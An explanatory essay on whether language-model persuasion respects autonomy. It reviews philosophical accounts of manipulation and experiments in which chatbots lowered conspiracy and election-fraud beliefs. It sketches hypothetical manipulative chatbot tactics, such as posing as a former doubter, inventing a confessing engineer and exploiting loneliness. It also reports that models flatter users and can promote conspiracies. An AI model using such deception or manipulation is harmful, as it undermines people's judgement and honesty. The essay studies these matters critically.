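# Rational persuasion by language models and the limits of respectful influence

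## What is rational persuasion, and why is it thought to respect people?

Rational persuasion means changing someone's mind by giving them reasons. Philosophers usually contrast it with coercion, which works by force or threat, and manipulation, which works by trickery or improper pressure. Most have regarded rational persuasion as harmless. The subject became practical when people began to argue with large language models, which are AI systems trained on text that can hold a conversation and write arguments on request. Anyone can argue with one at any hour, on almost any topic. If argument always respects the person who hears it, there is little to object to in this except errors of fact.

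Suppose Martin believes that NASA faked the Moon landings. He tells a chatbot that the flag ripples although the Moon has no air, and that the photographs show a black sky without stars. The chatbot explains that the flag hung from a rod along its top edge and swung when the astronauts twisted the pole into the ground. It says the astronauts set their cameras for sunlit rock, so the exposures were too short to record stars. It adds that the crews left reflectors on the surface, and that observatories still bounce lasers off them. Martin asks a few more questions, thinks it over, and decides that people probably did go. Psychologists have run similar conversations with large numbers of conspiracy believers, many of whom became less certain.

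### Coercion, manipulation and persuasion

The company behind the chatbot could coerce Martin by threatening to close his account and delete years of saved work unless he takes down his posts about the landings. Coercion gets someone to act by removing or worsening his options. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes it as constraining those options until the only rational course left is the one the coercer intends. Martin may well delete the posts, but he will probably go on believing them, since the threat gives him no evidence about what happened in 1969.

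Manipulation doesn't change Martin's options but interferes with how he chooses among them, a contrast many writers take from the philosopher Joseph Raz. For example, the chatbot could pose as a former doubter, or invent a NASA engineer who confessed that the hoax story was a prank. It could also infer from the conversation that Martin is lonely, and hint that his daughter would ring more often if he dropped the subject.

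Coercion and manipulation both threaten autonomy, which means deciding for oneself, by one's own judgement and values, what to believe and how to live. Susser and colleagues follow some other philosophers in dividing autonomy into competence and authenticity. Martin is competent if he can think through his choices, form intentions and act on them. Authenticity requires that he act on values and goals he would endorse as his own if he reflected on them, though he need not actually do so, since nobody examines every motive. Susser and colleagues also count emotions and convictions as part of deliberation, so a man can change his mind about Apollo partly because the photographs move him without losing his autonomy.

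In the original conversation, the chatbot did none of these things to Martin. It gave him facts relevant to his question, and he changed his mind because of them. This is roughly what rational persuasion means, but the definition needs to be more precise.

### Mitchell and Douglas's four conditions

Two Oxford philosophers have supplied a careful definition. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, write that A rationally persuades B to adopt an attitude, such as a belief or an intention, if:

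1. A causes B to adopt the attitude;
2. A does so purely by offering B reasons for it;
3. B adopts it on the strength of at least some of those reasons, having recognised them as reasons;
4. A intends all of this.

Under the first condition, an attempt counts as persuasion only if it succeeds. If Martin logs off unmoved, the chatbot has only tried to persuade him. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion* (McKenna, 2025) makes this point about persuasion in general.

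The second condition is that the persuader influences Martin through reasons alone. This excludes hypnotising him or stimulating his brain. Threats and bribes are harder to exclude, because a penalty for refusing and a reward for complying are both reasons to act. Mitchell and Douglas exclude them because the influencer has created a practical reason, moral or prudential, for adopting the attitude. They do allow a persuader to create evidence. When a meteorologist announces that it will rain tomorrow, her announcement is itself new evidence of rain, and she is still persuading rationally. If a chatbot answers Martin's points well but also flatters him, and the flattery helps persuade him, the conversation does not meet the condition.

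A telephone call illustrates the third condition. The caller urges a friend to replace her old mobile phone because it is insecure and could expose her personal data. The friend does not care about privacy, but she struggles to make out the words and decides for that reason that she would be better off with a new phone. The caller gave her reasons, she changed her mind while listening to them, and her decision was sensible, but the poor sound convinced her rather than the reasons. McKenna describes a similar failure, in which someone hears a case for higher taxes, does some research, and comes back convinced by different arguments. Philosophers call the general difficulty the problem of deviant causal chains. Mitchell and Douglas do not try to solve it, and assume that there is some right kind of causal link between reason and attitude.

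Martin's conversation could fail in the same way. He might give in because the replies come so quickly and fluently that he feels outclassed, and the transcript would look the same.

The fourth condition distinguishes persuading someone from happening to change their mind. If a photography student asks a chatbot about exposure times, and the answer happens to remove her doubts about the Apollo moon landings, nobody has persuaded her. A speaker can still want a particular result and be fair. Mitchell and Douglas imagine a climate expert who presents the evidence on both sides to a sceptic, confident that its weight will be enough to persuade him. They add that a speaker who sets out to persuade a crowd intends to persuade each member of it, including people she does not know are there.

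That last point helps with chatbots, because philosophers dispute whether a language model can intend anything, but its deployer plainly can. The deployer is the company, government or person who sets the model to persuade and chooses its aim. A deployer who instructs a model to argue against conspiracy theories intends to persuade every believer who talks to it. It is less clear that the deployer intends the particular reasons Martin receives, since the model composes them during the conversation.

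The definition also depends on what a reason is, which Mitchell and Douglas take to be a fact that really counts in favour of the attitude. Someone who passes off a glass of poison as water has given the drinker no reason to drink it, even if the drinker thinks otherwise. This is awkward for language models, which sometimes state falsehoods. Suppose the chatbot tells Martin that the crews brought back two tonnes of rock, when the true total for all six landings is about 382 kilograms, and this helps to convince him. His new belief is true, and nobody meant to deceive him, but the conversation still falls outside the definition because part of what convinced him was false and so wasn't a reason.

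Mitchell and Douglas also count only reasons that the persuader states explicitly. They exclude a film of people smoking that contains split-second images of damaged lungs, although the images present a fact about cigarettes. McKenna doubts that reasons must be explicit. A video of a factory farm with hardly any narration gives viewers reasons to think the farming is wrong. McKenna argues that a viewer who changes his mind on seeing it responds no less rationally than someone who read the same case as premises and a conclusion.

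Such cases do not refute Mitchell and Douglas, who claim only that meeting all four conditions is sufficient for rational persuasion. Something that misses one may still be rational persuasion of a looser kind. They want to start from cases that nobody would dispute, so that they can show that even these may wrong someone. So a conversation that fails a condition is not automatically manipulative. The two tonnes of rock were a blunder, and it would take a further argument to show that the blunder was manipulation.

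### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what that further argument would have to show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most proposals into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. For a study of argument, it is most useful to compare accounts that differ on whether a good argument could ever manipulate anyone.

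Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides, and the target is unaware of it and could not easily find out. Manipulators can do this by lying or by careful timing, as in the authors' imagined case of a psychiatrist's advertisement that reaches people thought to be depressed only at the hours when they are likely to feel worst. Coercion and rational persuasion are not manipulation under this definition, since people usually know when someone is threatening them or arguing with them. In their view, good intentions do not remove the harm, because manipulation harms the process of deciding. A hidden influence that led Martin to the truth about Apollo would still have harmed him, though a large enough benefit might justify it.

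But much manipulation happens openly. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, points to nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which people often notice and give in to anyway. Susser and colleagues suspect that open tempting and guilting are usually failed attempts at covert influence, because a person who notices the influence can take it into account. That reply works better for flattery than for nagging, since a child who nags for an ice cream hides nothing and succeeds by wearing the parent down.

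Noggle argues that manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake. His 1996 version, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rests on norms for states of mind: beliefs should be true, attention should go to what is relevant to the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. The manipulator tries to make the target fall short of one of these norms, as Iago does when he gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. Noggle extended the idea to pressure in 2020 and defended the wider account in a 2025 book. On this account, the parent who buys the ice cream also makes a mistake, because she acts against her own better judgement. It remains an open question whether all manipulative pressure works through such weakness of will.

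On this account, it is wrong for a chatbot to make Martin feel deeply ashamed of a harmless error, or to present its weakest point as decisive. Even if he ends up with a true belief, he may have made a mistake in reaching it. But defenders of the account disagree about whose standards determine what counts as a mistake. Noggle's 1996 version used the influencer's own standards, and other writers use objective ones. Under objective standards, a deployer who sincerely overrates a weak argument starts to look like a manipulator, which seems harsh. Using the influencer's standards avoids this but is too lenient on a deployer with poor judgement.

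Neither account gives much reason to object when a speaker uses true premises and sound reasoning and the listener weighs them correctly. Gorin (2014) argues in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that even this can be manipulation. The argument builds on the philosopher Claudia Mills's remark that manipulators judge reasons by whether they work, so a bad reason may serve them as well as a good one. Gorin adds that someone who cares only about the effect will readily use good reasons when they work.

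In one of Gorin's cases, a man plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. He spends those months giving her sensible advice and sound arguments so that she will believe the lie. Then he has to leave the country for good, and he never tells it. Everything he told her was true or well reasoned, and her evidence gave her good grounds to trust him. Gorin thinks the man was manipulating her all along. In another case, a presidential candidate cares only about global warming. She adopts whatever other policies poll well, argues for them persuasively, wins, and then pursues environmental policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin adds that the popular policies may even have been correct, so that people who voted for her platform had good reason to.

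Both characters also hide their intentions, and this may be what is wrong with how they persuade. Radim Belohrad, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. That would account for the liar and the candidate without appealing to their indifference to good reasons. A proper test of Gorin's idea would need a persuader who is open about the aim and indifferent only to the quality of the arguments.

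Suppose two deployers both announce that their chatbot will try to talk people out of believing in a Moon hoax. The first chooses arguments because they are good. The second tests a thousand arguments and keeps the ones that change the most minds, without checking whether they are good. Both chatbots send Martin the same text, every line of which is true, and the same facts persuade him in either case. On Gorin's account, arguably only the second deployer manipulated him. On Noggle's account, neither did, provided that Martin gave each fact its proper weight. The hidden-influence account could support either verdict, since Martin sees all of the arguments but not how the second deployer picked them.

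The second deployer's conversation can also satisfy all four of Mitchell and Douglas's conditions, none of which concerns why the persuader chose these reasons over others. If Gorin is right, the same exchange can be both rational persuasion and manipulation, so a persuader cannot rebut a charge of manipulation by replying that they gave only reasons.

### Mill and the default view

The idea that argument is a respectful way to influence people is much older than these definitions. John Stuart Mill famously stated it in *On Liberty* (1859) while setting out what philosophers now call the harm principle. It holds that society may exercise power over a person against his will only to prevent harm to others, and not merely for his own good, physical or moral. Mill meant this to restrain public opinion as well as the law, and he applied it to adults, leaving out children and others who need looking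 after.

Mill held that if a course of action would make a man happier, or would be wise or right, that is a good reason for "remonstrating with him, or reasoning with him, or persuading him, or entreating him", but not for compelling him or making him suffer if he refuses. This list is wider than rational persuasion, since to entreat is to plead and a remonstrance usually carries some reproach. Mill is separating compulsion from milder ways of pressing a point, and the passage does not address manipulation. Later in the book, he allows others to offer a person considerations to aid his judgement, and even to press them on him uninvited, so long as he remains the final judge.

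Many modern writers narrow Mill's list to giving reasons. They hold what can be called the default view, that whoever gives only reasons leaves the other person free to decide. Mitchell and Douglas explain that, on this view, the persuader respects the audience's autonomy and does no wrong because the audience can still make up their own minds. They go on to reject the view as a universal rule. Susser and colleagues come close to it when they call persuasion almost always acceptable.

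There are good reasons for the default view. Persuasion is a form of power, at least on the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition, which Noggle cites: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. But it is an unusual form of power because it works through the other person's judgement. Martin can check the story about the reflectors, answer back, or decide that the chatbot has missed his point, and he faces no penalty for remaining unconvinced. Offering him evidence also treats him as someone who can follow it, which a threat does not.

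The view that rational persuasion respects people combines a psychological claim with a moral one. The psychological claim is that a person who meets a strong argument can in practice weigh it and reject it. The moral claim is that a persuader who leaves the person able to do so has done them no wrong. The moral claim could be false even if the psychological one is true. Suppose a neighbour corners a man at his wife's funeral to persuade him of something. The neighbour offers only good reasons, and the man is free to reject them all, but most people would still say that the neighbour had behaved badly.

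## Do conversations with language models durably change beliefs?

If chatbots rarely changed people's minds, or changed them only briefly, it would matter much less whether their arguments respect their readers. Until recently, psychologists had reason to doubt that arguments would change many minds, at least about conspiracy theories. A popular view was that these theories satisfy a need, such as a need for certainty or a sense of control, and that people who want to believe them will disregard evidence and arguments against them. There was also little evidence that anyone had argued committed believers out of their theories.

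Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier arguments against conspiracy theories had been too general. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and two people may hold the same one for different reasons. A leaflet explaining why the flag ripples in the moon landing footage doesn't help someone who doubts the landing because the photos show no stars. A language model can respond to whatever the person brings up, so they used one to test whether evidence tailored to each person's reasons would reduce belief.

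### The 2024 experiments

The team recruited Americans from an online panel of paid research participants, with quotas to match the census on age, gender, race and ethnicity. In Study 1, which ran over four days in January 2024, each participant described a conspiracy theory they found credible, then the evidence that had first led them to believe it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed these answers into a single sentence, which the participant rated from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true").

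Most earlier research had given people a fixed list of theories to rate. Here participants chose their own, so the model had to argue against something they believed, in roughly the form in which they believed it. The researchers excluded people who rated their sentence below 50, people who had not really described a conspiracy theory, and people whose views the model had summarised wrongly.

They then randomly assigned 60% of the remaining participants to discuss the theory with GPT-4 Turbo. The model received the participant's reasons and rating, and an instruction to "very effectively persuade" them that the theory was unsupported. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The conversation had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average, and the model's replies were often hundreds of words long. The other 40% had a conversation of the same length about the American medical system,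 their experiences with firefighters, or whether they preferred dogs or cats. Everyone then rated their sentence again.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more among those who had discussed their theory than in the control group. In Study 2, which repeated the procedure with new participants and small changes, such as disabling copy and paste to make it harder for people to have a chatbot write their answers, the difference was 12.3 points. In Study 1, 27.4% of those who discussed their theory ended up below 50, meaning they thought it more likely false than true, against 2.4% of the control group. Most of the others who discussed their theory still leaned towards believing it, though often with less confidence.

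The effect was smaller for people who said the theory was extremely important to their view of the world. Their belief fell by an estimated 5.8 points relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4). Costello and colleagues emphasise that the conversations worked even on entrenched believers, but this estimate only barely supports that claim, because the lower end of the interval is close to zero. The effect tended to be larger for people who had more trust in AI or in institutions.

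The researchers contacted the Study 1 participants again after 10 days and after two months. Average belief had barely changed since the end of the conversation, by an estimated 0.6 of a point at 10 days and close to zero at two months. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, and they may have been the ones who had gone back to their old view. When the researchers assumed that all of them had returned to their starting belief, they still found an effect of 12.7 points. The evidence that the effect lasts two months comes from only one of the two samples, since only Study 1 had these follow-ups.

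The conversations in Study 1 may also have slightly weakened belief in conspiracy theories that participants had not discussed with the model. Participants rated 15 well-known theories before and after the conversation. For the undiscussed theories that a participant had believed at the start, belief fell by 9.4 points in the treatment group and 3.3 points in the control group. A difference of about five points remained after two months.

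The control group's belief fell even though nobody had argued with them, because ratings are noisy. If researchers select theories that a person rates above 50, some of those ratings will be higher than the person's usual opinion and will tend to be lower next time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it also matters for the question of how quickly these effects fade.

Costello and colleagues regard the spillover as a sign that people took the arguments seriously, but it could also be a demand effect. Participants who have just spent eight minutes hearing that a conspiracy theory is unfounded can guess what the researchers think of conspiracy theories, and may report less belief in other theories to please them. Neither 2024 study had a condition that could separate this effect from real persuasion, although participants answering a short survey two months later have less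 reason to answer out of politeness.

### Why a 20% drop is not a 20-point drop

Costello and colleagues summarise their result as a reduction in belief of about 20%, relative to participants' initial belief. If Martin starts at 80, a 20% reduction is 16 points and takes him to 64, while a 20-point reduction would take him to 60. If he starts at 55, a 20% reduction is 11 points. The Decoder's *Tailored AI counter-evidence can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, study finds* reported a drop of about 20 percentage points, which somewhat overstates the result.

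The percentages also differ from the points in that they don't subtract the control group's change. In Study 1, belief fell by 21.4% in the treatment group and 1.0% in the control group. In Study 2, it fell by 19.4% and 2.9%. The headline figure of about 20% is therefore the fall in belief among people who talked about their theory, including any fall that would have happened anyway. The 16.8 and 12.3 points are differences between the two groups, so they are better estimates of the conversation's effect.

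An average reduction in belief of 20% could come from everyone becoming slightly less sure or from a minority changing their minds completely, so it doesn't mean that 20% of believers gave up their theory. Martin's score of 64 is still closer to "probably true" (75 on the scale) than to "uncertain".

### The expression of concern and the correction

In February 2026 the paper won the Newcomb Cleveland Prize of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*. By mid-June the journal had issued an expression of concern about the paper, a notice that alerts readers to possible problems while the editors look into them.

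*Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the notice Phelan released for the association, describes two faults. The screening rules stated in the paper did not match those used in the analysis code, and a code-merging error had added extra rows to the public dataset. After learning that some of the published values were hard to reproduce, the authors investigated and reported their findings to the journal. They also supplied a corrected analysis, whose results they said matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

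In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Costello told Retraction Watch that none of his paper's findings or conclusions would change. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said in the same article that he and his students at Dartmouth College had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. This is better evidence than an author's assurance about his own paper, because an error in the 2024 data could not have produced an effect in the Dartmouth experiments.

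On 29 September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand deposited corrected data in the public archive Dryad. Correct screening reduces the Study 1 sample from 774 people to 748 and leaves 1,346 in Study 2. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 gave complete ratings before and after the conversation, and the researchers now report that number instead of the original 2,190. They still report a reduction in belief of about 20% that lasted two months and spread to other conspiracy beliefs.

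The effects reported in points above come from the original analysis, so they are best read as approximate. *Science* does not appear to have published a final notice by early December 2026.

### Antisemitic conspiracy theories

The most informative later test examined beliefs that should be harder to change. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one of six such theories, for example that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. These ideas are centuries old and often accompany a dislike of Jews, so it would be unsurprising if facts made little difference. The team included all three psychologists from the 2024 paper but used a different company's model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

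As before, participants described their belief and the evidence for it, and rated their confidence. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. The first discussed the belief with Claude, which had instructions to debunk it. The second, a control group, talked to Claude about working from home. The third read a statement that called their belief a dangerous conspiracy theory but gave no arguments against it.

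The discussion reduced belief by 13.1 points compared with the control conversation and by 9.3 points compared with the bare statement, so the bare statement accounts for perhaps four points of the effect and the rest depended on the discussion.

This third group is the best evidence so far against demand effects. Its members knew exactly what the researchers thought of their belief, and their ratings changed only a little. This doesn't rule out demand effects, because someone who has exchanged messages with a polite opponent may feel more pressure to concede than someone who has read one disapproving sentence. But it would be surprising if this pressure accounted for most of a 13-point difference. *Just the Facts* (2026) examines which part of the conversation is responsible by telling the model, in one condition, to persuade without using facts.

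Rabb and colleagues also tested whether participants came to view Jews more favourably. On average they did not, but among the 266 who had rated Jews unfavourably at the start, those who discussed their belief became 7.3 points more favourable than the control group.

### How much was left after a month?

Between 35 and 44 days later, 896 of the 1,224 participants rated their belief again. Rabb and colleagues report that 49% of the original effect was still detectable. Those who had argued with Claude kept about 80% of their initial drop. Their average rating was 82.3 before the conversation, 67.4 straight after it, and 70.3 a month later, so the 49% figure does not mean that they had drifted halfway back to their old belief.

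The two percentages measure different things. To get the 49%, the researchers calculated how much each person's belief had changed from before the conversation to just after it, and from before it to a month later. They then estimated how well the first change predicted the second among people who had started with the same belief. The coefficient would be 1 if everyone had kept exactly their initial change, and 0 if that change did not predict the later one at all. The estimate was 0.49, which means, roughly, that someone who dropped 20 points on the day would be about 10 points lower a month later than someone who had started at the same level and had not moved.

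The gap narrowed mostly because belief fell in the control group. Everyone had qualified for the study by expressing a high level of belief, and some had given ratings that were unusually high for them. A month later, those ratings had regressed towards the mean. Belief rose only slightly among the people who had argued with Claude.

The lower figure is a fairer measure of what the conversation achieved, since part of the fall in belief would have happened without it. The averages are more useful for judging whether people returned to their old beliefs, and they suggest that most had not. Some of the contrast with the 2024 study also comes from what the researchers chose to report. Costello and colleagues reported how much belief had risen again since the conversation, which was hardly at all. By that measure, belief among the antisemitism participants had risen about three points.

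Rabb and colleagues also did a simpler check by comparing the groups directly at the follow-up. The effect on conspiracy belief was still statistically significant, but the improvement in attitudes towards Jews was not. With the other method, they estimated that 53% of that improvement remained. The subgroup had only 266 people at the start and fewer a month later, so it is hard to tell whether the improvement lasted.

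### Election fraud and breaking news

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. In one version of the conversation, the model tailored information to the participant's particular claim, and in another it also appealed to the participant's values. Both versions reduced confidence in the claim by about the same amount, and by more than either an unrelated conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong.

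These studies do not settle whether committed believers are harder to move. The strongest deniers showed the largest drops, but the conversation worked somewhat less well on the most conspiratorial participants in the antisemitism study, and less well on those for whom the theory mattered most in the 2024 experiments. The results are hard to compare partly because being certain of a theory, caring about it and believing many others like it are different things, and the researchers measured them separately. Someone who starts at 95 also has more room to drop than someone who starts at 55.

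In all these cases, journalists and historians had spent years or decades answering the theory before the model argued against it. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports tests conducted after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the fatal shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In the days after the attempt on Trump's life, the public knew almost nothing about the gunman or his motives. Short conversations still reduced belief in the theories that were forming, and there were some signs that the effect carried over to how people judged later, related events. With so little evidence available, a model presumably has to rely more on pointing out what nobody yet knows and less on explaining established facts, such as how a flag moves in a vacuum.

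### Persuading voters

Most conspiracy theories are false, and a believer who discusses one with a chatbot may be hearing the counter-evidence for the first time. Voters choosing between presidential candidates, by contrast, have usually heard arguments from both sides, and their choice depends partly on values. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether conversation would change voters' minds too.

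In the late summer of 2024, over 2,300 Americans placed themselves on a 100-point scale between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. Each then had a three-round conversation with a model that argued for one of the candidates. The model had instructions to be respectful and stick to facts, and participants knew that it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

The effects were much smaller than those on conspiracy beliefs. Vargiu and Nai (2025), who discuss the experiment in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the average shift at two to three points. People who already supported the model's candidate hardly moved. Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, gives average shifts of two to four points for people who argued with a model that supported the opposing candidate. In a separate experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic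 drugs, the effects reached double figures. Many voters had probably never thought much about psychedelics, while almost everyone already had a view of Trump, which may explain the difference.

Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. Participants who had talked to the pro-Harris model were about three percentage points more likely to choose Harris than those who had talked to the pro-Trump model. Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland produced gaps of six to ten points. These gaps are larger than the shift from a single conversation because they compare people whom the models pushed in opposite directions. In Canada, for example, support for Mark Carney rose 5.0 points among people who talked to the pro-Carney model, but was 8.4 points higher after the conversation than among people who talked to his opponent's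 model.

According to Vargiu and Nai, about a third of the American experiment's effect on candidate preference remained after a month, a shift of about one point or slightly less. Rabb and colleagues, who found that about half of the effect on antisemitic conspiracy beliefs remained after a month, took their method of measuring persistence from this experiment, so the two figures can be roughly compared.

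The election campaign may explain some of the difference. For several weeks after the conversations, participants encountered advertisements, news and arguments with relatives, much of it contradicting what they had heard from the model. Someone who had talked about the Moon landings probably heard nothing more about them. If that is right, how long persuasion lasts depends a good deal on what people hear next. But the experiments also differed in their topics, models and participants, and none of them varied how much counter-argument people met afterwards.

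A one-point shift can still matter in a close election. Rand told Scientific American that the initial shift was "not a huge effect" but substantially larger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. They add that voters in an ordinary campaign encounter many competing messages and can ignore any source. Participants in the experiment spent about six minutes on one side's case.

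### Who took part, and what did they report?

Everyone in the main experiments had signed up to answer questions for money, which makes it easier to hold their attention through three rounds of argument than it would be on the open internet. Costello and colleagues doubt that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a chatbot like theirs, and they had no data on people active in conspiracy groups.

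Some evidence about people who come of their own accord is available from debunkbot.com, a public website where the team put its chatbot. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) examined the results. Over 30,000 people had visited, but the vast majority left without finishing a conversation, and about a third of those who finished withheld their data. The remaining sample was unusual in that 68% leaned Democratic and people with doctorates outnumbered those with only a high-school diploma.

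Of these volunteers, 61% reported being less certain of their theory afterwards, 23% reported no change and 17% reported being more certain. The most common pattern was a certainty of 100 both before and after. The website had no control group, and Dollman suspects that some visitors were trolling, so the chatbot may not really have strengthened the beliefs of the 17%. Even so, a substantial minority of people who sought out a debunking chatbot kept their belief, or said they did. Most of their messages were under 50 words, while the chatbot's usually ran to over 400.

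All of these results are also self-reports. Participants move a slider to show what they believe, and nobody checks whether they later share fewer videos about the Moon hoax or vote differently. Costello and colleagues asked about behaviour in Study 2, but only about what participants intended to do. Participants who had discussed their theory were more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted it and to argue with people who believed it, but they showed no clear change in their willingness to join a protest in support of it.

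Most of the evidence comes from one group of researchers. Rand, Pennycook and Costello's own list, *Human-AI dialogue research*, has more than a dozen papers on subjects including climate change, HPV vaccination and attitudes towards Muslims. It is reassuring that the method works across so many topics, but much of the work shares researchers and a basic design, so a flaw in either could recur across papers. The Dartmouth experiments help address this concern.

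It seems safe to conclude that a few minutes of conversation with a language model can lower people's stated belief in a conspiracy theory by ten points or more, and that much of the change usually lasts at least a month. But Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models could also increase such beliefs.

It also doesn't follow that the change is permanent. Costello and colleagues followed up after two months, Rabb and colleagues after about five weeks, and Lin and colleagues after one month. Martin may have believed in the Moon hoax for thirty years, and his friends may still believe in it. Two months is too short to tell what he would think after another year with them.

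## Do people change their minds because of the reasons they are given?

Under Mitchell and Douglas's third condition, a conversation that lowers Martin's belief in the Moon hoax is rational persuasion only if he changes his mind because of the reasons themselves. He might have warmed to the chatbot's manner, enjoyed hearing that his doubts were understandable, or assumed that a computer would know. His ratings before and after would look the same in every case, so psychologists have tried removing parts of the conversation to see which ones are needed to lower belief.

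### Taking away the facts

Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested this most thoroughly in *Just the Facts*. They randomly assigned each of 1,290 American conspiracy believers to one of eight versions of a three-round conversation with GPT-4. The baseline followed their 2024 design, and each of the other seven versions changed one feature of it.

| Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
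|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Inform only | They told the model to give accurate information, not to persuade | 11.6 |
| Concise | They told the model to keep its replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Debate | They told participants that they would be debating the AI | 11.9 |
| Announced intent | They told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| General statement | Participants rated a summary of their belief that left out their own evidence | 13.3 |
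| Early rating | Participants rated their belief before describing their evidence in detail | 10.3 |
| No facts | They told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the no-facts version clearly weakened the effect. Its instructions ruled out counter-evidence, alternative explanations, critical thinking and any other persuasion based on reasons, though the model still had to make clear that it thought the theory was false. The model used analogies, stories and appeals to feelings instead. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked participants to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11. It made 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

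In the original design, participants rated a sentence that often included their own evidence. Martin might therefore have lowered his rating only because he had given up his point about the flag, while still believing that NASA faked the landings. The general-statement version left the evidence out of the sentence, and belief fell just as much.

An earlier draft of *Just the Facts*, with 1,297 participants, described the no-facts result as a null effect. The November 2026 analysis finds a small effect of 3.8 points, though part of that is probably noise. In a second experiment, the scores of people who chatted with the model about pets, firefighters or the medical system also dropped by 1.4 points.

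The no-facts instruction took away the model's facts, sources and arguments together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered most. GPT-4 may also be bad at persuading people by other means, and a gifted preacher under the same restriction might have done better.

Announcing the intent to persuade made little difference. Belief fell by 9.1 points instead of 10.9, a gap that could easily be chance. This matters for the hidden-influence account of manipulation because it suggests that the conversation's effect doesn't depend on concealing its purpose. But most of the groups had only about 130 people, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, more than half of the effect. The announcement also appeared next to a sentence, shown to every group, that called the AI "neutral and non-judgmental". And *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*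 (2026), which covered 60 political issues, found that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion. A warning may well make persuasion less effective, at least in politics, but the conspiracy conversations still reduced belief when people were warned.

### Warmth, authority and values

*Just the Facts* also gives some evidence against the idea that people changed their minds because they felt understood. The researchers had another model rate GPT-4's opening messages for several persuasive strategies. The inform-only messages did much less to validate the participant or find common ground than the baseline messages, yet they reduced belief just as much. The no-facts messages were as warm as the baseline but lost most of the effect.

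In the second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, some participants had even less opportunity to build rapport with the model. They read a single message that answered their particular reasons, and could not reply. Their belief fell by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for those who had the full conversation.

Language models write ingratiating replies. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) had three older models reply to posts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. Nearly all of the models' replies expressed trust in the poster, often by opening with the phrase in the paper's title. Expressions of trust were among the rarest features of the human replies that had changed a poster's mind. In 83% of comparisons, crowdworkers judged the model's reply more likely than the human one to change the poster's view. But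 they were guessing what would persuade someone else, and a reader can prefer the politer reply without being persuaded by it.

Deference to the AI's authority is harder to rule out. *Just the Facts* reports that, in pooled data from three experiments, each additional point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale was associated with a further drop in belief of about two points. But even among people whose trust was well below average, belief fell by 10.7 points relative to a control group.

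In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 participants each discuss a doubtful belief with GPT-4o for two rounds. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, and they varied whether the model wrote in a human-like conversational style. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points on average, and belief in other claims that most experts reject, such as pseudoscience, fell by 5. Neither what participants were told nor the model's style made a detectable difference.

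The disguise worked only in part. In the "expert" group, 45% of people later wrote as if their partner had been human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The experiment shows that people needn't think they are talking to a machine to change their minds. But both labels suggest authority, so someone who defers to whoever seems to know more could have deferred in either group. A stricter test would attribute the same messages to a stranger with no qualifications.

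Two other experiments suggest that the source does affect how persuasive an argument is. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* labelled its chatbot as either AI or human and concluded that it works "despite being perceived as AI", which would mean that being seen as AI makes a chatbot less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued for the consensus view among economists and was less persuasive to people who had reason to think it biased. Discounting a biased source is sensible, so this doesn't show that these people ignored the arguments.

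If facts are what persuade people, fitting them to a person's values should add little. The election-fraud experiments in *Dialogues on Democracy* support this. For the values version, the researchers gave the model a summary of what each participant cared about and told it to tailor its arguments to those values without making it obvious that it had the summary. On whether fraud had changed the 2020 result, the information-based version did better by an estimated 1.3 points, which could easily be chance. But the values version also answered the participant's own reasoning, so the comparison tests whether values add anything to evidence, not how well an appeal to values alone would work.

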